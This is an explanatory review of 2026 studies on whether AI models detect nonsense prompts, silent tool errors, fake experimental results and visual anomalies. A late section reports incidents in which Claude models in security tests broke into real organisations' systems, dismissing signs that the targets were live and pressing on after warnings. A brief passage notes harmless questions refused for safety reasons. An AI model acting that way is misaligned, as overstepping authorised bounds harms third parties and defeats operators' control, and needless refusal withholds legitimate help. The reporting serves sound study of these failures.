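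Anthropic's models improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.1 rejected 43% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 91%. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* dates the change to late 2025, before which every company's models accepted nonsense at least half the time. OpenAI's models rose from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4, a bigger improvement than Arena suggests when it says that OpenAI's and Google's models have not improved much. Google's models rose from 15% to 48%, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arena concludes that the ability depends on particular training choices, not just on model size. Its ranking covers the models of early 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all replaced their leading models since then, so it is a poor guide to which current model to trust.

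In several model families, writing out a chain of reasoning before answering made models worse at noticing that a question was wrong. Arena suggests that this happens because companies train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the models put the extra effort into building an answer instead of examining the question. Scoring rules that reward guessing would encourage the same behavior.

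### Noticing nonsense and declining to answer it

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2* is a critique based on the 8,000 responses that Gostev published. Its main objection is that the grading rewards a style of refusal as well as detection. Under the grading instructions, a model that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers helpfully scores zero, just like a model that fails to detect the nonsense. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term but then defined it and built a scoring system around it, and all three judges gave the answer zero.

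In the failed responses, models did not often notice that the question was wrong. Ashita Orbis searched the 3,242 failed responses for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194, or 6%. A wider search that included words like "metaphor" raised the figure to about 25%, but the added words appeared more often in failed answers than in successful ones, so they are poor evidence that a model had noticed anything. Counting the 6% as partial successes would raise DeepSeek's average score from 0.43 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 2, OpenAI's from 0.77 to 0.78 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36. The objection that these responses deserve some credit is right in principle, but accepting it hardly affects the ranking.

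It does show that a model can detect a problem with a question without acting on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash detected the anomaly but continued, and would have given a user a scoring system for a legal concept that does not exist. Ashita Orbis accepts that grading only what the user sees is reasonable for safety purposes.

The critique matters more for the finding about reasoning. In 25 comparisons of the same model with different amounts of reasoning, more reasoning helped in 8, hurt in 11 and made no clear difference in 6. Reasoning made Claude's answers slightly shorter and other models' answers longer, and longer answers tended to lose marks because the judges had to decide whether the answer outweighed the objection. But the correlation between change in length and change in score was −0.38, so length accounts for about a seventh of the variation in score changes. Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning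 rejected one question outright. With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent" and built an answer from psychological theories. Ashita Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second answer, which the grading marked down. Arena's explanation fits the case better, since the extra reasoning went into making the question answerable.

The judges were another possible source of bias, because one of them was the winning model. They disagreed on 30% of responses. The GPT judge rated OpenAI's models higher than the other two judges did, but the Claude judge rated Anthropic's slightly lower, so favouritism does not explain Claude's lead.

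A more basic limitation is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. The test cannot measure how often a model wrongly rejects a strange question that makes sense, which was Davis's worry about GPT-3. Speckmann and Unkelbach's Moses experiment could measure wrong rejections because it included sound questions.

### The car-wash question

Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The question makes sense, and the answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too. But the question closely resembles ordinary ones about short trips, where the sensible answer is to walk. Tang (2026) reports in *BrainBench* that when the company Opper AI put a question of this kind to 53 models, most recommended walking.

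Tang wrote 100 questions, five for each of 20 kinds of trap. In one, an internet connection is down, and the choice is between googling the solution and phoning the provider. Of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, with 80.3% of its answers correct. GPT-5.4 without extended thinking scored 70.7% and GPT-4o 39.7%. Questions like the car-wash one were among the hardest, with an average score of 40%, and GPT-4o got none of them right. The best model answered every question with an embedded false premise correctly but only 40% of those that depended on what someone could see from a particular position. The model gave the right answer on every run for only 74% of the questions. Translating the test into Chinese lowered the average by less than three points, so English phrasing is not the main cause of the errors.

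The test is small, and some of its details are doubtful. Each category has five questions, so one question is worth 20 points of the category's score. Tang describes ten runs per question but also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. Extended thinking raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points each, but it lowered GPT-5.4's score on simple physics by 27 points, a difference that may come from about four responses. Three questions got no correct answers from any model. Tang calls these shared blind spots, but the test had no formal human baseline, so we can't rule out that the official answers are debatable.

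According to Tang, the models know that a car must be present at a car wash but fail to use this knowledge, because walking is the right answer in most situations that sound similar. In their review of research on such errors, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) likewise found that models often stick to learned patterns when the context has changed. Brachman and Levesque drew the same distinction between having everyday knowledge and using it. But Tang inferred that the models have this knowledge and did not test for it, which would require asking about the fact separately.

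### Facts that a model knows but does not apply

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each of 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. In their illustration, the physicist contributed greatly to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and the choices are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may choose Einstein despite the "not", because special relativity is so strongly associated with him. Two separate questions checked whether the model knew the relevant fact about each person. The models had no search or other tools.

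With little thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time. In 61% of those errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. With more thinking, its error rate fell to 6.2%, and the share of errors where it had answered both separate questions correctly fell to 36%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong only 2.5% of the time with little thinking, but it had answered both separate questions correctly in 78% of those cases. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time, and six of the eight configurations made no mistakes. So models sometimes fail to apply a fact they can state when asked separately, and including the fact in the prompt nearly always fixes the problem.

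More thinking also cut DeepSeek's error rate from 37.2% to 10.6%, but it barely changed GPT-5.2's and did not improve Gemini's.

Hu and colleagues then wrote 500 questions about everyday constraints, each with two possible actions. In one, an inspector is waiting to test the emergency brake switch on a trailer, and the options are to tow the trailer over or to walk there without it. In another, someone has to get a message to the lighting operator at a live show, and the options are to send a text to the operator's headset system or to tap them on the shoulder and speak. Each question contains all the information needed to choose. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

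| Model | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 182 | 36.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on BullshitBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected only 37% of the nonsense. But on the everyday questions, Gemini made fewer than a quarter as many mistakes as Claude. This suggests that a model's ability to reject nonsense is a poor predictor of its ability to notice when a detail rules out the obvious answer. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different settings, and because Hu and colleagues used GPT to write the everyday questions and Claude to alter them.

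Their explanation for both kinds of error is that a common association in the training data can outweigh a rarer one that the question calls for. In the car-wash question, "50 metres" is a cue for choosing transport by distance, and "car wash" is a cue for getting the car there. Let π be how often a cue and its task occurred together in training, and let q be how strongly each line of thought favours its own answer. Then, approximately,

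P(walk) / P(drive) ≥ (π_distance / π_car wash) × (q_distance / q_car wash)

If the distance pairing was ten times as common and both lines of thought are equally decisive, the odds that the model recommends walking will be at least ten to one.

This result assumes that nothing else in the question shifts the balance between the two cues, which is close to assuming the failure the result is supposed to explain. Hu and colleagues say that the assumption suits cues that rarely appeared together in training. If the cues often appeared together in training, the model may have learned which one matters, and the error may disappear. This is a problem for tests such as the car-wash question, which has circulated widely. A later model may answer it correctly because its training data included discussions of it, and the correct answer would not be evidence that the model handles such questions correctly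 in general.

The frequency explanation remains a hypothesis because nobody outside the companies can count the associations in the training data. The crude version, that models pick the wrong scientist because he or she is more famous, does not fit the results, since the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. If frequency is the cause, it must work through specific associations, such as between a person and an award, rather than through general fame.

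### Easy questions, asked again and again

A model that gets an easy question right once may get it wrong the next time, or fail when a small detail changes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured both problems in *Humanity's First Exam*. They started from failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same types. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

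A new question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and the failure would look absurd in so capable a system. Kelly and colleagues then wrote variants that kept the logic but changed names, order or layout, and kept only the variants that at least one model also got wrong. Four people tried each original question, and at least three had to get it right. After further checks, 544 questions remained, in 136 families of four. More than half of the questions include an image.

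Each of 18 models then answered every question six times, without tools. If c of the six answers are correct, the probability that k answers drawn from them are all correct is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(6, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With k = 4, there are 15 ways to choose four answers from six. If five of the six are correct, only 5 of those 15 choices avoid the wrong one, so the score is 33%, although the model was right 83% of the time. With four correct it is 7%, and with three or fewer it is zero. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions, which is the probability that 16 tries, four at each question, all succeed.

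The table gives results for five of the models. The third column shows what the second column would be if each try had the same chance of failing, independently of the others.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16 if errors were independent | All 16, vision questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% | 62.4% |
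| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 44.7% | 6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% | 21.3% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is well above 70% because its errors cluster on particular questions. Its score hardly drops between one try (97.8%) and four tries at the same question (97.5%), so it gets nearly every question right every time and about 11 of the 544 wrong almost every time. It would have failed many more families if the same number of errors had been spread evenly.

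Asking again rarely catches this kind of error, because the model usually gets the same question wrong again, so a consistent answer is no evidence that it is right. Asking a similar question does not help much either. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the question families where the model failed at all, it failed on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly all six times. For example, a model may miscount the keys in one photograph but count them correctly in three similar ones.

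Different models often fail on the same question, too. Two or more models failed in 122 of the families, and in 83 of these, at least half of the failed tries were on a single question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Something specific to that variant must have caused the failures, since the other three variants had the same logic and people had checked that its answer was clear. Weaker models are less consistent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

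Some of the failures were safety refusals, although all the questions were harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, and without these refusals its score for all 16 tries would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, agreed on 84% of the cases. About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual errors, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. In 8%, or roughly 440 of nearly 59,000 total responses, the tested model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Most of the questions contain no false premise, so this figure does not measure how often models accept one. Only three of the 136 families test whether a model recognises that something did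 not happen or does not exist.

On those three families, more thinking raised the score for 16 tries by an average of 20 points across the 18 models. This is the opposite of Arena's finding about older models and nonsense questions. Three families are very little evidence, but the grading depended on the final answer rather than the tone of a refusal, which avoids one of the complications in BullshitBench. Thinking helped much less on vision questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

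Kelly and colleagues chose the questions because models had failed them, so the scores do not estimate how often a model makes mistakes in everyday use. The models that failed were those of spring and early summer 2026, and 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after the questions were complete. The selection therefore did not directly target those 16, although they may well share weaknesses with earlier models.

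### When the anomaly is in a picture

Visual errors matter for common sense because a model cannot question something it has misread. If it counts nine boxes on a pallet that holds eight, a delivery note for nine will look correct. An agent's tools can also return wrong results without an error message.

In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested what people infer from a scene at a glance. Their 522 questions about images and videos include whether a vehicle will fit between two parked cars and why someone chasing a bus stops running. People answered 93.1% correctly, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly at its highest reasoning effort. It scored 6.6% without the images and videos, so it was not simply guessing from the wording.

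The bus question asks for the cause of something odd, as do other questions in the test about earlier events or people's motives. Models did worst on social questions, averaging 24% compared with 34% for the rest. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of the failures to misread visual evidence, 41% to wrong inferences about things the scene does not show, and only 5% to faulty logic. For these tasks, most of the difficulty comes before any step-by-step reasoning.

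The questions in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) are more basic, such as counting objects or following a line through intersections. Three people had to answer each of the 2,876 questions correctly before it was included. Even though a model received credit for a question if any of three tries succeeded, the best score was 65.6%, again from GPT-6 Astra, which reached 27.5% on counting. But Su and colleagues had also removed questions that models already answered easily, which lowers every score.

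GPT-6 Astra took all three visual tests of late 2026, which consist of questions that people find easy. It correctly answered 98.0% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam in at least one of four tries, 65.6% in HumanSightBench in at least one of three, and 53.6% in Humanity's Sixth Sense in a single try. The choice of questions evidently matters as much as the model, so none of these percentages measures how well models see in general. The results do show that a leading model of autumn 2026 still gets many questions wrong that nearly everyone gets right.

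### Whether it matters that people fail too

One reply is that people make silly mistakes too, and Humanity's First Exam supports it. On the original question of each final family, people working alone with pen and paper were right 90.8% of the time. The 12 best models all scored higher than that on a single try at the full set. The human figure is also inflated, because any question that fewer than three of four people answered correctly had already been removed. Before that filter and the later checks, people were right 80.3% of the time. People did not attempt the variants or repeat a question, so there is no human score to compare with the results for 16 tries.

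People also fell for false premises. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty, an error much like the Moses illusion. The filter then removed that question, so the exam leaves out the false premises that fool people most and can't be used to test whether models handle them better.

But people and models make different mistakes. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do better on the types people found harder. People did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right. Models had some of their lowest accuracy on counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. The human and model figures come from somewhat different sets of questions, and all the questions were originally written to make models fail, so the strength of the correlation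 may differ in ordinary work. The five models used in writing the questions showed the same broad order of difficulty on the full set of 315 that people attempted.

The reply is therefore right that people are unreliable too, but people and models are not interchangeable. People are good at checking a model's count of objects in a photograph, but they may be worse than the model at logic. Reviewers also cannot rely on their own sense of difficulty to decide what to check, because they will miss some of the model's errors on questions that look easy. Models were right on 89% of tries at the questions that all four people had answered correctly, and on 93% at those that one person had missed.

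## Whether AI agents notice wrong results and ask why

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an online shopping system with a user who mainly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. During development, the system's profile tool summarized this user's interests as "local sports". After an update that gave too much weight to one word, it returned "blockchain". The call succeeded without an error message, and the label was valid. An agent that accepts the label may look for products to suit a blockchain enthusiast, choose one and recommend it, with each step following sensibly from the one before.

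A silent error is a wrong result that arrives in the usual format, without an error message. To recover from this one, the agent has to notice that the label doesn't fit someone who watches football, find out what went wrong, and change the recommendation. Researchers have planted silent errors in agents' work to see which of these steps fails.

### Errors with and without a message

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how much difference an error message makes. In simulated environments, six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. In most of the 1,920 trials, one tool call went wrong. In some of these, the agent received an error message because the tool timed out, was no longer available, or rejected the call as if someone had renamed one of its inputs. In others, the call succeeded but returned a wrong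 value of the right type, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list with an item missing. The next call to the same tool worked normally, so the agent could recover by repeating the call.

A separate model then read the call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether anything had gone wrong. Its judgments matched Kraishan's on 86% of the 92 trials that both judged.

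| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final records matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Worked normally | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timed out | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Was unavailable | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Rejected a renamed input | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Returned a wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials across the three faults with an error message, and in 58.8% of trials with wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. If we assume that they would have objected to the same share of wrong values regardless of the error, then they noticed the error in 44% of the remaining trials (32 of 73.2 percentage points). The same correction gives 88% for faults with an error message. Without the baseline, an agent that objected to everything would get a perfect score, as it would on BullshitBench.

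The three error messages call for different responses, since an agent can retry after a timeout but has to find another way if a tool is gone. Agents still noticed all three at almost the same rate. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the message rather than to the content a tool returns. To notice a wrong value, such as more fuel than a car's tank can hold, an agent has to compare it with something else it knows.

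Wrong values appear to do little damage in the last column, because even two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended with the same records only 63.3% of the time. But the column covers only what the agent did to the records, so it misses cases where the agent passes a wrong balance on to the user and leaves the records correct.

Kraishan also compared three models that reason at length before acting with three closely related models that don't. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered no more often. Only one of the three pairs showed clear differences on its own, so the result may not apply to reasoning models in general, though it resembles what Arena found with nonsense questions.

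For one pair of models, Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what the agent expected. The instruction did not improve detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. These figures depend on what agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but did not mention it counts as having missed it. The models, which include Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were also well behind the best of autumn 2026.

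### From noticing to a correct answer

Zhang and colleagues gave every agent the same starting point, whereas in Kraishan's trials each agent reached the fault in its own way. They took records of real e-commerce workflows, cut each one off after an important value, and had ten models continue from there. Each of the 167 cases came in three versions, with the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an obvious failure. In the last two versions, the agent could get reliable evidence by calling the original tool again.

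With the correct value, the models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks. They completed 28% to 40% with the wrong value and 51% to 56% with an obvious failure. The models noticed 21% to 34% of the silent errors. Zhang and colleagues counted an error as noticed only if the agent identified an anomaly and took some step to deal with it. This test is stricter than Kraishan's, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but it noticed only a third of the errors and kept barely half of its normal success rate.

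Noticing an error was often not enough to complete the task. Agents that noticed an error and called the original tool again completed 66% of their tasks, compared with 39% for those that didn't call it again. Repeating the call produced the correct value in 59% of cases, almost always on the first attempt. Some agents made new mistakes after obtaining the correct data. One worked out the correct timestamps and used them in its next call, but then changed its definition of the "opening warm-up" and picked the wrong comment. Others added claims about a user's habits that the corrected data did not support.

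Agents had the most trouble noticing wrong categories, such as "blockchain" in place of "local sports". They caught 10% to 12% of these errors, compared with 34% of wrong numbers. A category can be ordinary in itself and look wrong only beside other facts, like traffic lights on the back of a truck. Agents noticed errors near the start of a workflow more often than later ones, but they recovered from the early errors less often, perhaps because more of the remaining work depended on the wrong value.

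Zhang and colleagues then tested a remedy called State Checker. Before using any tool result, the agent had to treat it as possibly unreliable and consider whether to verify it. All three models tested with State Checker noticed more errors and went back to the original tool more often, and GLM-5.2 more than tripled its rate of repeat calls. But task success rose only modestly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8. The separate step changed the agents' behaviour where Kraishan's one-line instruction had not, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. State Checker also depends on the tool being right the second time, so if the tool has a lasting fault, a repeat call will only confirm the error.

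### How research agents handle surprising results

Repeating a call can show that a value was wrong, but not why. Research agents, which plan experiments and interpret the results, are a better test of whether AI agents ask why, because explaining unexpected results is a large part of research.

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into maps of the questions each one investigated. An agent proposed a question and a study, received a written result, and then chose whether to repeat the study, take up another question or draw a conclusion. Some results were fakes, prepared in advance to be plausible but contradict the paper. A fake counted as spotted if the agent immediately asked to repeat the study. In a control, models judged whether each fake, shown in isolation, was scientifically valid.

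Many models did no better than about 50% in the control, and the share of fakes they spotted could fall even lower during an investigation. Cui calls this "cognitive tunneling" and suggests that agents become so focused on making progress and keeping their account coherent that they stop examining the latest result.

The comparison does not establish that much. In the control, a model had to answer a direct question about validity. During an investigation, it had to choose to repeat a study when the other two options would move the work forward. The agents also rarely repeated a study after a genuine result. Suppose an agent repeats 30% of the studies with fake results and 2% of those with genuine ones. A coin toss would catch more of the fakes, but it would also reject half of the genuine results, so the agent is much better at telling them apart. Its low score would come from a high threshold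 for repeating work, like Claude Opus 4.1's threshold for flagging road scenes. Whatever the cause, the agents carried many fake results into their later reasoning. The tested models date from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do with evidence once they have it. Three models carried out tasks in eight scientific fields. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, mostly involved following a procedure. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metals in a solution by adding chemicals and observing what happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled a sample of the written records, marking each place where an agent stated a hypothesis, tested it, gathered evidence or changed its mind. In a check of 25 records,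 these labels agreed with human ones about 96% of the time.

In 65% of the records, the agent formed a hypothesis from evidence. But 53% contained a hypothesis that it never tried to test, and in 68% it gathered a result and did not use it. Only 26% of the records showed the agent revising a belief because evidence had refuted it, and 7% showed it running several independent tests of one hypothesis.

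These percentages count records in which a pattern occurs, so the 68% figure doesn't mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence. A long record offers many chances to leave one result unused, and some unused results do no harm. Agents ignored evidence most often in the procedural tasks, which they were best at. Likewise, an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. But harmless cases like these can't be the whole explanation, because even the best agent scored below 60% on the broadest versions of two hypothesis-driven tasks. On the harder tasks, showing agents the opening steps of a successful attempt didn't help. Success improved only when Ríos-García and colleagues supplied a nearly complete solution. The three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) are all old by the standards of late 2026.

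One reason AI agents may fail to question wrong results is their training data. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that scientific papers mostly report what worked. They leave out failed attempts and how researchers came to suspect that an odd measurement meant a theory was wrong. Models trained on papers therefore get many conclusions but few examples of someone giving up a hypothesis. In battery research, for instance, an unexpected conductivity reading might mean that scientists have misunderstood how charge moves through a material, but the paper argues that current systems would discard it as noise.

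Bisht and colleagues make an exception for mathematics, where a proof checker reports a mistake within seconds. This fits Kraishan's finding that agents are best at noticing failures that produce error messages. A wrong laboratory measurement usually produces no such message. The argument about training is plausible, but Bisht and colleagues did not test it by training a model on records of failure.

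### Finding an anomaly and following it up

Two newer models did better at explaining an anomaly than at finding one. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery in a chain of hypotheses*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol to discover a hidden equation. In each of 12 rounds, a model proposed equations and chose two new points to measure. A program fitted the equations to the data. As one input increased, the output declined smoothly except for a narrow peak that covered 7% of that input's range. The starting data all lay outside the peak, so they gave no hint of it.

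A randomly chosen point has a 93% chance of missing the peak. Over 24 measurements, the chance of hitting it at least once is therefore

1 − 0.93²⁴ ≈ 82%

Sonnet 5.5 measured inside the peak in 19 of 32 trials, and GPT-6.1-Sol did so in one. Always measuring the middle of the widest gap would have succeeded in all 32.

The models did worse than chance partly because they tended to measure where their best equations disagreed. This is a standard strategy in experimental design, but here the leading equations all described a smooth decline and agreed about the unmeasured region, so the models tended to measure elsewhere. GPT-6.1-Sol followed the strategy more closely and made 70% of its measurements at two values of the input. A preference for whole-number inputs also contributed. Sonnet 5.5 reached 19 of the 23 peaks that contained a whole number and none of the nine that lay between two whole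 numbers.

At this stage the models had no anomaly to notice, because they had not measured where one might be. Once Sonnet 5.5 measured inside the peak, it often reasoned well. In 19 of Cang's 64 trials with this model, a reading inside the peak was above the smooth curve by at least ten times the measurement noise. In 16 of those 19, the leading equation then gained a peak. The model found the correct equation in all ten trials in which it measured at least three positions across the peak. In eight of the ten trials that failed after a strong reading, that reading came in the last three rounds, when little time remained for further measurements.

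### Whether models only appear to reason

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models only appear to perform abduction, Peirce's term for reasoning from a surprising fact to a possible cause. They distinguish weak abduction, which produces a plausible hypothesis, from strong abduction, which chooses the best of several. A chatbot can seem to do both. If asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, it may suggest a weak battery or thick oil, then name the battery as the more likely cause. Floridi and colleagues say that the model has reproduced the form of the explanations in its training text without weighing any causes. They add that models tend to offer an explanation even when none is justified, whereas a person might ask for more information.

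Models sometimes outperform people on tests of reasoning. Floridi and colleagues reply to this objection that a model may have seen many similar problems, like a student who has memorised worked examples, and that it can fail when a problem changes slightly. They also answer the objection that comparing models with human reasoners makes models sound like people, saying that they compare only the structure of the output and do not credit models with beliefs.

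If they are right, we should expect agents to produce explanations easily but do little to test or revise them. The records that Ríos-García and colleagues studied largely fit this expectation, but Cang's trials fit it less well. When Sonnet 5.5 obtained a reading that a smooth curve could not explain, it usually proposed a peak that could, and in the successful trials it took further measurements to establish the peak's height, position and width. In Peirce's terms, the reading is the surprising fact C, the peak is the hypothesis A, and the further measurements are the test. Cang varied the peak's position from trial to trial, so the model could not have recalled it from its training text.

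Floridi and colleagues could answer that the model had outside help. They accept that other systems can check a model's output against reality, but think the need for such systems supports their view. In Cang's trials, a separate program fitted and ranked the equations. But the model proposed the peak and decided where to measure next, and human scientists also leave curve fitting to computers.

It matters more in practice whether a model's explanations change with the evidence and lead to useful tests than what happens inside the model or whether that counts as reasoning, which these findings don't settle. Cang's trials show that the explanations can meet this practical standard, at least when the anomaly is large and the model has time to follow it up. The experiments with silent errors and fake results show that models often don't look for an explanation, because they accept the result.

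### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

An agent can also notice a problem and then answer as if there were none. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, call this "noticing without acting". They took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells and edited the data supplied with each. In one version they removed the evidence for the correct answer, and in another they reversed it so that the data supported a different option. A calculation fixed in advance confirmed that each edit had the intended effect.

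When the evidence was missing, agents based on three Claude models reported in 35% of runs that the data were not enough to answer the question. In 84% of those runs, or about 29% of all runs with missing evidence, they gave the expected answer anyway. One agent had to name the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels, but Zhang and Li had deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noted that PECAM1 was not in the list of genes, then chose it as "the only option left", and the benchmark marked the answer fully correct.

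The form of the test was partly responsible. If a question has no option to decline, a warning followed by a best guess may be the most helpful response. When Zhang and Li added an option to say that the data were insufficient, agents gave the expected answer less than half as often when the evidence was missing, and did just as well as before on intact data. This suggests that some agents would have acted on what they noticed if the original test had included that option. The missing option doesn't explain the other 65% of runs, in which agents never said that the data were insufficient.

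Keeping the original answer is harder to excuse this way when the evidence was reversed, because the data then supported another available option. Agents chose that option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. A biologist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established knowledge, but would normally say so. In most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent mentioned no conflict. But the agent claimed that the data fully supported its answer in only 13% of them, so many agents had apparently noticed some mismatch.

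Prior knowledge explains much of this. The Claude agents answered 95% of the original questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but when they recognised a gene's name, they often kept the answer they already associated with it, despite their analysis. The common associations behind the car-wash error may work similarly.

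Hiding the names, however, removes the knowledge an agent needs to recognise reversed data as strange, so it does not produce common sense. An agent that follows such data without comment fails to ask why they contradict what biologists know, and so does an agent that ignores them without comment. Someone may have mislabelled a sample, or the established view may be wrong, so an agent should check before it relies on the data or the established view.

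### When models discounted signs that a test was real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four occurred during security tests in which a model had to break into a fictional target. The model was told that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

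In July, Anthropic first explained that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise because they falsely believed they were in a simulation. It also noted that such exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target would not be clear evidence that something was wrong. The September assessment is more critical, concluding that the models had considerable evidence that the systems were real, tended to disregard or misinterpret it, and were reckless in pursuing their task.

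The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time, and they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its steps. In 72% it described the results as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the system was real. Unlike many of the models in Cui's control, it could therefore interpret the evidence when shown each result separately, but it seldom did so while pursuing its task.

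The fresh copies had not seen the rest of the record, including the instructions about a simulation, so part of the difference may come from trust in what the operators had written, which is usually reasonable. Further experiments suggest that this trust was not the whole problem. Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. At one point in the incident, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of runs with the clearer signs, up from 11% without them, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. It always abandoned the original route only when it was told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to continue.

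The model's own recent activity also seemed to make it more likely to continue. When Anthropic reminded the model of the task's limits immediately before the next step, it stopped 90% of the time. When the same reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to continue contributed to how the model interpreted new evidence. The agents that Kraishan and Cui tested may also have given less attention to the result because they were focused on the task, although neither experiment isolated that cause.

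Two other incidents went wrong at different steps. An internal research model spent considerable time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, but concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once. However, when Anthropic reran the incident from earlier points, the model usually carried on, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned this. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has not examined it in the same depth.

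Much of this analysis depends on the models' written accounts of their reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced them, and on other models' grading of those accounts. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, and has given METR, an outside research group, access to investigate independently.

Newer Claude models show less of this biased reasoning. Anthropic could not identify a single cause, but found that additional alignment training reduced it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at rates that Anthropic considers concerning. Anthropic is cautious about applying this result to real systems. Before every harmful action, the newer models had correctly stated that their surroundings were simulated.

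## Whether a model notices its own mistakes

In the security incidents that Anthropic investigated, a model's own recent activity seemed to make it more likely to continue what it was doing. This may be partly because of how language models write. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could follow the text so far, picks one and adds it to the text. That text includes what the model has already written, so a wrong number affects the probabilities of later tokens. The model has to continue a passage that begins with its own mistake, whereas it only has to reply to a user's mistake.

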